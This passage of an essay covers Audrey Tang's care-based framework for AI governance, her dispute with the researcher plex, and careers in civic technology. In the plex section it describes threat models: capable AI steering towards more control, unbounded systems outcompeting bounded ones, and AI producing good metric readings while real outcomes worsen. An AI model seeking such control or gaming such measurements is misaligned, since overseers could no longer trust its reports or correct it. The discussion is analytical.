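Tang and Caroline Green, who hosted the Oxford podcast, have tried to turn these methods into a general framework. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *6-Pack of Care* (2025), Tang explains why she bases it on the ethics of care. She argues that an algorithm that maximises one outcome, such as the time people spend on a website, tends to damage whatever it doesn't measure, including people's relationships. She also thinks universal rules work badly between parties as unequal as people and machines. She compares AI to a gardener who moves thousands of times faster than the plants, and says a good gardener works at the speed of the garden. In her view, the ethics of care suits this situation because it assumes that one side has more power.

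The first five parts broadly follow the political theorist Joan Tronto's phases of care. Attentiveness means finding out what people need before optimising anything. Responsibility means publicly committing to meet that need, and competence means meeting it well. Responsiveness means letting the people who receive the care judge the result and have it corrected. Solidarity extends this to cooperation between groups. The sixth part, symbiosis, is about AI systems and communities living together without any one system taking over.

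Tang and Green illustrate attentiveness with a city that launches a chatbot after a flood to help people apply for emergency cash. People can send voice notes or texts in their own language. The city records where needs differ, since renters and homeowners have different proof of what they lost. Each contributor can see how the city used their words and press a button to say "that's not what I meant". For responsibility, Tang looks to documents like OpenAI's Model Spec, which she regards as public pledges. In her view, a company that includes an assembly's conclusions in its pledge can be called responsible. She also wants such pledges to come with deadlines, remedies and preferably independent oversight, which the labs have mostly not yet supplied.

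Symbiosis depends on what Tang calls *kami*, after the spirits that inhabit particular places in Japanese tradition. A kami is an AI system that serves one community and has limits on its scope, budget and speed. For example, the kami of a river has no authority over the forest. If a task concerns both, their systems cooperate for as long as necessary, and neither gains permanent control. One of Tang's practical examples is gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that checks content against any code of conduct a community writes in plain language.

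Some readers objected that the framework seems to assume that AI is already mostly aligned and barely addresses systems that go rogue. Tang replied by distinguishing two kinds of alignment. Vertical alignment makes a single system loyal to the person or group it serves. Horizontal alignment keeps a society of loyal systems from falling into conflict, which could happen if every company and government had an AI that perfectly pursued its owner's interests. The 6-Pack is meant for horizontal alignment. This is a real problem and it is reasonable to treat it separately, but the plan still requires kami to stay within their limits. If nobody knows how to make a very capable system do that, the horizontal plan fails too.

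### The dispute with plex

In a conversation with Tang published in 2025, the alignment researcher plex objected that a more capable AI system sees further ahead and can steer towards situations that give it still more control. Where many such systems compete, plex argued, those that devote few resources to looking after people will gradually outgrow those that devote many. Plex thought that a rule requiring each system to look after 100,000 people would only lead each one to comply using as few resources as possible. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, powerful AIs called Minds live safely alongside humans, but plex attributed this to the Minds' shared values, which would lead them to unite against any Mind that turned on people.

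Tang agreed that a community which spends its resources on looking after itself can lose to an aggressor that saves its own for conquest. She proposed technology that favours defence. If protecting a community takes fewer resources than attacking it, a modest system can hold off a much more ambitious one, and there is little to gain from being ambitious. She conceded that this isn't yet the case, so for now the larger players would have to police rule-breakers. Plex replied that a developer can move gradually towards unbounded systems, and that hiding this takes much less effort than detecting it. Tang compared the problem to a strategy game in which the opening moves don't reveal who means to cheat. The comparison describes the difficulty well but doesn't solve it, and her proposal works only if defence has the advantage.

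Tang and Plex also disagreed about which AI systems would make more money. Tang thought that investors would avoid unbounded systems once everyone knew that steerable ones paid better, just as manufacturers had stopped making Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. Plex thought that unbounded systems would pay far better, because many customers would tell an AI to build them a billion-dollar company. Plex also considered Freon an easy case, since good substitutes existed and switching cost little. Tang replied that the alternatives were not yet commercially ready at scale when countries agreed to phase out such chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, and that the deadline forced companies to develop them.

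Tang was right about the history, but her best example, the treaty on Freon, undermined her original suggestion that profit would favour safe systems, because the treaty overrode the market. She also did not answer plex's remark that nobody has held back a technology as economically and strategically important as AI. A country that secretly built the most capable AI might gain power over all the others, a much stronger incentive to cheat than the cheap refrigerators a country could get by secretly making Freon.

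Plex's last argument is that people and companies, without meaning harm, hand decisions to AI one at a time because it is convenient and helps them compete, until human choices hardly matter. Tang proposed making public preferences so visible that nobody could ignore the growing gap between what people want and what they get. Local dashboards might show "polarization per minute", which in *Democratization* she compares to measuring carbon dioxide in parts per million. Plex thought this would help for a while, but that a sufficiently capable AI would learn to produce good readings while the things people cared about got worse. Tang suggested that values are much easier to settle within a small community, and that communities could then resolve their differences level by level. Plex found this plausible but worried that every local step might look fine while the whole system went wrong. Of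 the three disputes, Tang answered this one most fully, but plex still expected her measures to do little more than delay the problem.

Tang's strongest reply, which hardly depended on kami, was that if people became good enough at coordinating, they could find out that the next step in AI was too dangerous and decide together not to take it. Plex called that a way to win. Plex still thought powerful AI would need a general theory of alignment, but endorsed Tang's work on coordination as one of the most useful current approaches. Plex also suggested using her methods now to ask humanity what future it wants and to help alignment researchers, who often lack a common vocabulary, understand one another.

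### Tang on slowing AI in 2026

Tang usually talks about present harms. In *Democratization* she says Taiwan does "not talk about future extinction risk" and concentrates on the fraud people already experience. But a heading in *2026-08-29 Platform Originals* (Tang, 2026), the record of a public talk, gives a rule that also covers larger dangers: experiment freely where harm is reversible, and strengthen testing, accountability and institutional limits where it isn't. Tang also calls centralised oversight a bottleneck, since no ministry can monitor millions of AI agents, and wants co-operatives, charities and other civic groups to audit them.

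Tang applied the rule a month later in an interview for Japanese television (*2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, Tang, 2026). Asked whether it was time to slow AI development, she said that growing capabilities are good in themselves, and that the question is whether society's ability to check for damage can keep up. She compared AI systems to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. She said translation tools are known to be safe and should be developed faster. For systems that we understand even less than rockets, she wants the computing power to go to safer uses instead. This would amount to a pause for the companies building the most powerful general models, though Tang doesn't call it one.

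Tang said that irreversible harm is serious enough even without extinction. If an AI wrecked the networks that people use for video calls and shared documents, countries would struggle to cooperate in the next pandemic, and one disaster would make others worse. She described the Morris worm, a program that disabled a sizeable part of the early internet in 1988, as a warning shot because the network recovered. She isn't alarmed by a large model training a smaller one, as OpenAI reported doing in July 2026, but worries more about a model training a more powerful successor. This is close to plex's fear that each generation might lose some of what made the last one safe. Tang now says that if checks fall behind, AI "may become impossible to stop".

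Tang advises deciding what an AI is for and then training a model for that purpose, because a model that only predicts how proteins fold is much easier to check than one that can do anything. The leading companies sell general models because customers want to use them for everything, so someone would have to make these companies build narrower ones. Tang would prefer to start with a citizens' assembly. Frazier (2026) introduces an interview with her in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* by noting that Americans increasingly want AI regulation but that polls give only a broad idea of which kind. The Taiwanese participants' change of mind about algorithms suggests that an assembly could do better. But to redirect computing power, governments in every country capable of building such systems would also need ways to see who is training what and the authority to stop them.

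## What the case means for someone choosing a career

Citizens' assemblies on AI need staff to run them, write their software and get their results to people with authority. Some paid jobs already exist for this work, mostly in small teams, though few have "AI governance" in the title.

### Where the work is

Governments offer the most established jobs. In 2022 Taiwan had around 100 participation officers across 32 ministries. Their work is part accounting and part mediation, with very little programming, as one of their cases shows. About 8,000 people petitioned to move Taiwan's clocks forward an hour, out of Beijing's time zone, and a rival petition of similar size opposed the change. Each ministry calculated its share of the costs, such as those to the stock exchange and energy use, and then people from both camps met face to face. The petitioners mainly wanted the world to see Taiwan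 as distinct. Tang told 80,000 Hours that both sides eventually agreed the money would achieve more if spent on publicising things like same-sex marriage.

Engaged California, a state platform that any department can use to consult residents, needs people with similar skills. Tang described its start in a 2025 conversation with Polly Curtis, who runs the British think tank Demos (the transcript is on SayIt, Tang's online archive). The state had planned to begin with children's use of social media, but the Los Angeles wildfires broke out on the day of the launch, so it began with the wildfires instead. More than 6,000 people registered. Someone who joins such a team to work on AI may spend the first year on another subject.

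Software developers work on tools for recording discussions, grouping comments and helping people take turns. Employers include Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Cortico, a non-profit co-founded by Deb Roy of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues) includes an essay in which Roy, Tang and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig complain that the existing tools don't work well together. That leaves developers plenty to do, but AI is making the programming much quicker. Tang added Spanish and Mandarin to Frankly, an open-source discussion platform, in about ten minutes by telling an AI what she wanted.

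In August 2026 Tang told an audience that people who dislike their captioning software can now have an AI agent write a better version overnight. She thinks this creates a need for translators, who explain to engineers, officials and ordinary users which old limits no longer apply. She also thinks people can move freely between these roles whatever they studied. Her view is encouraging for anyone without a computing degree, but less so for someone who hopes to make a living building the tools.

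Non-profits such as the Collective Intelligence Project, DemocracyNext and Metagov design trials, recruit participants, analyse the results and look for someone to use them. C/Change's *Aligning Technology Development with Public Input* describes the Collective Intelligence Project as prototyping better ways to gather public views and pass them to decision makers. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to give community assemblies a place in international AI governance, is easier to join, but it offers experience rather than a salary. People can say on its sign-up form that they want to organise an assembly, and in September 2026 the campaign was working on a common design for these assemblies.

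AI companies also have some interest in public deliberation. In a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba asks Tang how far it could settle decisions on AI policy. The closest match among current teams is probably Anthropic's Societal Impacts team. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Anthropic Societal Impacts team* describes it as a technical group that studies how people use AI in the real world. Ekpotu's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* (2026) reports that the team became part of the Anthropic Institute, launched on 11 March 2026. Anthropic says the institute employs machine learning engineers, economists and social scientists. Studying how people use AI is different from asking them how it should behave, so applicants who want to do the latter may want to check how much of it the team does.

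### Two routes into AI governance

Saffron Huang studied applied mathematics at Harvard, with a secondary in government. Harvard SEAS's *Alumni profile* reports that a 2019 trip to Peru to study illegal mining convinced her that technical solutions achieve little without political will. She interned at the British foreign ministry and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which hired her as a research engineer after she graduated. In September 2022 she co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project. She used Polis as one of her examples and planned to start with small experiments on the policies of particular companies, one of which was the 2023 experiment with Anthropic.

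The Knight First Amendment Institute's page on Saffron Huang lists her as a research scientist on Anthropic's Societal Impacts team who still advises the project she founded. She has also worked at the UK AI Safety Institute. The joint experiment may well have helped her get the job at Anthropic, but she was an AI engineer before she worked on digital democracy, which makes her a very different candidate from someone who has only organised consultations.

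Takahiro Anno also began with AI, which he studied at the University of Tokyo before working as a software engineer. According to Tang, he read *Plurality* a month before Tokyo's 2024 election for governor and based his campaign on it. She has also said that he decided to run after they talked online. He collected suggestions with Polis and Talk to the City, a tool that sorts large numbers of comments by theme, and kept revising his programme in public. Voters could phone a clone of his voice with questions. He came fifth of 56 candidates with more than 150,000 votes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*.

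His losing campaign helped him because it showed the whole city his methods working. Tang says the winner, Yuriko Koike, was impressed enough to bring him into GovTech Tokyo to set up similar listening tools for the metropolitan government. He founded a party, Team Mirai, in May 2025 and won a seat in the upper house of parliament that July. Asia Times (2026) reported that in February 2026 the party won 3.97 million votes, or 6.9 per cent, and 11 seats in the lower house.

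Japan fills part of its lower house by proportional representation. In Britain or the United States, a new party with 6.9 per cent of the vote spread evenly nationwide would probably win no seats. The same election gave the governing party an overwhelming victory, so Anno's members can't pass laws without its support. His programme is also more about using AI than controlling it. The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026) mentions government chatbots and self-driving buses, and quotes him comparing AI to fire, as Tang does. He does take the technology seriously. In July 2026 he said its effects could equal or exceed those of the Industrial Revolution, according to News On Japan's *AI Will Change the Way Countries Are Run, Says Mirai Leader*. But a legislator who promotes AI services isn't necessarily working on the risks that most concern safety researchers.

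### Tang's remarks on careers and a first project

In 2022 Tang described people moving in both directions between volunteer projects and government. Many civic technologists had spent time in government digital teams. Civil servants also joined volunteer projects, sometimes under pseudonyms, because a working prototype made a new service less risky and reduced their overtime. The government also paid interns, many of them first-year graduate students in design, for two to four months. They chose one public service, talked to people who had complained about it and redesigned it, and then usually left for the private sector. An internship like this lets someone find out within a few months whether the work suits them, but it doesn't by itself lead to a permanent post.

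Tang also wanted critics to show what they would do instead, as g0v's volunteers did when readers couldn't bookmark entries in the education ministry's online dictionary. She admitted that this works only where outsiders can legally get the data, which rules out state secrets, private information and trade secrets. Many ministries lent staff to her office, but the defence ministry never did. The most powerful AI systems are similarly closed to outsiders, because companies keep the models secret. Outsiders can improve how people are consulted about such a system, but they can't build a better version of it and offer it back.

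Tang's advice to Curtis on consultations suggests a first project, although she didn't offer it as career advice. She said that asking people how they feel about "AI governance" is too vague to produce much of use. Taiwan first asked people to imagine a good future with AI in 2040 and then asked what stood in its way. Most chose problems such as online fraud and deepfakes, which led to the 2024 assembly. Tang also said that for consultation to become part of government, people must feel that the problem is urgent and a leader must promise in advance to answer whatever they say.

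Suppose a city council is about to let a chatbot answer questions about housing benefit. The organiser could ask tenants one narrow question: when should the chatbot pass you to a person? Before anyone answers, the head of housing records what the council already plans to do and promises in writing to respond within 60 days to the five proposals with the broadest support. A hundred tenants take part in a Polis survey, with telephone help for those who need it, and a dozen of them meet the staff. The organiser then publishes every proposal, the council's reply and any change to the chatbot, and checks a year later whether the change has lasted.

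The project succeeds if the council makes a change that wasn't in its original plan. Unless that plan is in writing, the organiser can't tell whether the project caused the change or the council would have made it anyway. Taiwan's law on scam advertisements and Barcelona's high approval rate are hard to interpret for the same reason. A refusal with reasons would be a lesser result, but the organiser would still have something to show an employer. If the council never replies, the project has failed, even if thousands of tenants took part.

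### 80,000 Hours on AI for better decisions

*Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (Qureshi, 2025) gives 80,000 Hours' advice on a wider field. Some of the tools it covers, such as AI fact-checkers and forecasting systems, help people work out what is true or likely. Others help groups cooperate. For example, an AI negotiator might test thousands of possible agreements before proposing one, and a verification system might check whether rival countries are keeping a promise. Polis would fit among the tools for cooperation, but none of Qureshi's main examples is a public consultation, so support for this field is not necessarily support for Tang's programme.

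Qureshi rates the area as promising because advanced AI could force societies to make more important decisions in less time, while only a handful of projects are building tools to help. She also points out that useful technology can arrive late. The technology behind mRNA vaccines was proven in the mid-2000s, but the Covid vaccines arrived only in late 2020. If a reliable way to verify safety agreements came even a few months sooner, countries might be able to settle them before anyone built a dangerous system.

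She would like perhaps a few hundred more people in the field, particularly entrepreneurial people who are comfortable with uncertainty and good at choosing projects. They needn't be programmers, since projects also need managers, designers and people who can persuade institutions to adopt the tools. But she warns that there are few concrete jobs, and advises people to build a network in AI safety and get help with project ideas before committing. In a forum post announcing the article, Zershaaneh Qureshi adds that readers might do even more good in one of 80,000 Hours' top priority areas.

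One of the three reasons she considers for staying away is that companies may build the tools anyway, so a newcomer would add little. She replies that having the tools sooner still helps, and that the market neglects some uses, such as forecasts with no value to traders. This suggests concentrating on adoption in public consultation. General AI models can already summarise thousands of comments, but a company has little reason to spend months persuading a ministry to answer them.

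Work on such tools might also speed up dangerous AI by attracting investment or improving abilities such as planning. Qureshi thinks the effect is tiny beside the billions already going into AI, and recommends safer projects such as fact-checking. The worry applies mainly to people building systems that forecast and plan, and hardly at all to those working on a consultation about a council chatbot.

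Her answer on misuse is weaker. She argues that most harmful decisions come from mistakes and failures to cooperate, because few people have truly malicious aims. But a few such people in powerful positions could do a great deal of damage. She recognises this when she discusses the danger of a power grab and calls for wide access to the tools. Consultation software can also be misused. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels of Metagov criticise systems that use people's data without consent to simulate their opinions, so that officials can claim public input without asking the public. Someone who learns to analyse opinions with AI may well be asked to build such a system.

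### Jobs, power and time

The shortage of jobs is a serious objection. Qureshi estimates that the field could use a few hundred people, but nobody has promised to pay them. Someone with savings or a flexible employer can start a project, but others may need to do this work as part of an ordinary job in government, design or research.

Tang's start is also hard to copy. At 33 she became a "reverse mentor" to the Taiwanese cabinet, under a scheme in which people under 35 advised ministers. The president was deeply unpopular at the time, and a more confident government might not have asked her. Anno's case shows that other openings exist, but he also needed a favourable voting system and a rival willing to hire him. A newcomer can prepare for such an opening but can't plan a career around when it will come.

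People who do get in may still find that they can only advise, as vTaiwan's volunteers did. Micah Sifry, writing in the same collection as Barry and colleagues, cites two online schemes from Barack Obama's presidency as examples of how a platform can attract many people and give them little influence. Paris is a more hopeful case. Its city council wrote a permanent citizens' assembly's role into its own rules in 2021, and in July 2024 it passed a bill on homelessness written by the assembly. The members had met politicians and civil servants three times to turn 43 ideas into 20 measures. Claudia Chwalisz, who runs DemocracyNext, calls it the first time a major political body directly passed a citizens' assembly's bill. The council still had the final vote, and a city has little power over the companies that build frontier AI. A job applicant can at least ask whether an assembly's role is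 in the rules or depends on one sympathetic politician.

Time may be the biggest problem. Qureshi (2026) discussed it with Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who takes seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research within a few years. Todd cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who sees a 60 per cent chance of this happening by the end of 2028. If it does, AI companies might make about five years' progress in one year. But Todd also considers slower scenarios, including one in which progress levels off for decades.

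If AI takes over AI research by 2028, a student who starts a two-year degree now may finish too late to influence the most important decisions. Paris took three years to get from new rules to a citizens' bill. Taiwan's fraud law came much faster, but the government was probably preparing it already. On the 2028 timeline, the useful people are mostly those who already work for a government or an AI company and can add a consultation to an upcoming decision. If AI progress levels off, there is time to build permanent institutions and train people to run them.

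Todd thinks not everyone needs to plan for the shortest timeline. A senior official can do a lot this year, while a new graduate may have much more influence in ten years. That is sensible, but it gives a graduate who believes in the shortest timeline a reason to look for a job where extra staff are useful immediately.

Meanwhile, demand for regulation is growing, though Frazier considers it an open question who should regulate. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore calls for a worldwide citizens' assembly independent of governments and AI companies. Her proposal is similar to Tang's but separate from it. Legislators who want more detail than a poll provides could use people who can run a good assembly. But they can also pass laws without an assembly, so growing demand for regulation creates more certain work for people who draft and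 enforce it.

For most people who want to influence AI soon, direct policy work therefore looks like the safer choice. The jobs are clearer, and the results can bind companies. Todd says employers also badly need people in operations and communications, and newcomers can move into these roles within months. People with strong technical skills may do more by testing models. Todd mentions that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has about 30 promising projects but enough staff to begin only one or two each quarter. Civic technology makes most sense for people who already know how to run consultations or have access to an authority that wants one, and for policy staff who can add it to their skills.

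This comparison rests on judgement, because there seem to be no data on how many people have moved from civic technology into AI governance, how many tried and failed, or what they achieved compared with people in policy or technical jobs. Huang and Anno are visible because they succeeded. A project like the one on the housing chatbot is a way to deal with that uncertainty in months instead of years, and Todd recommends a portfolio project to people applying for other AI jobs too.
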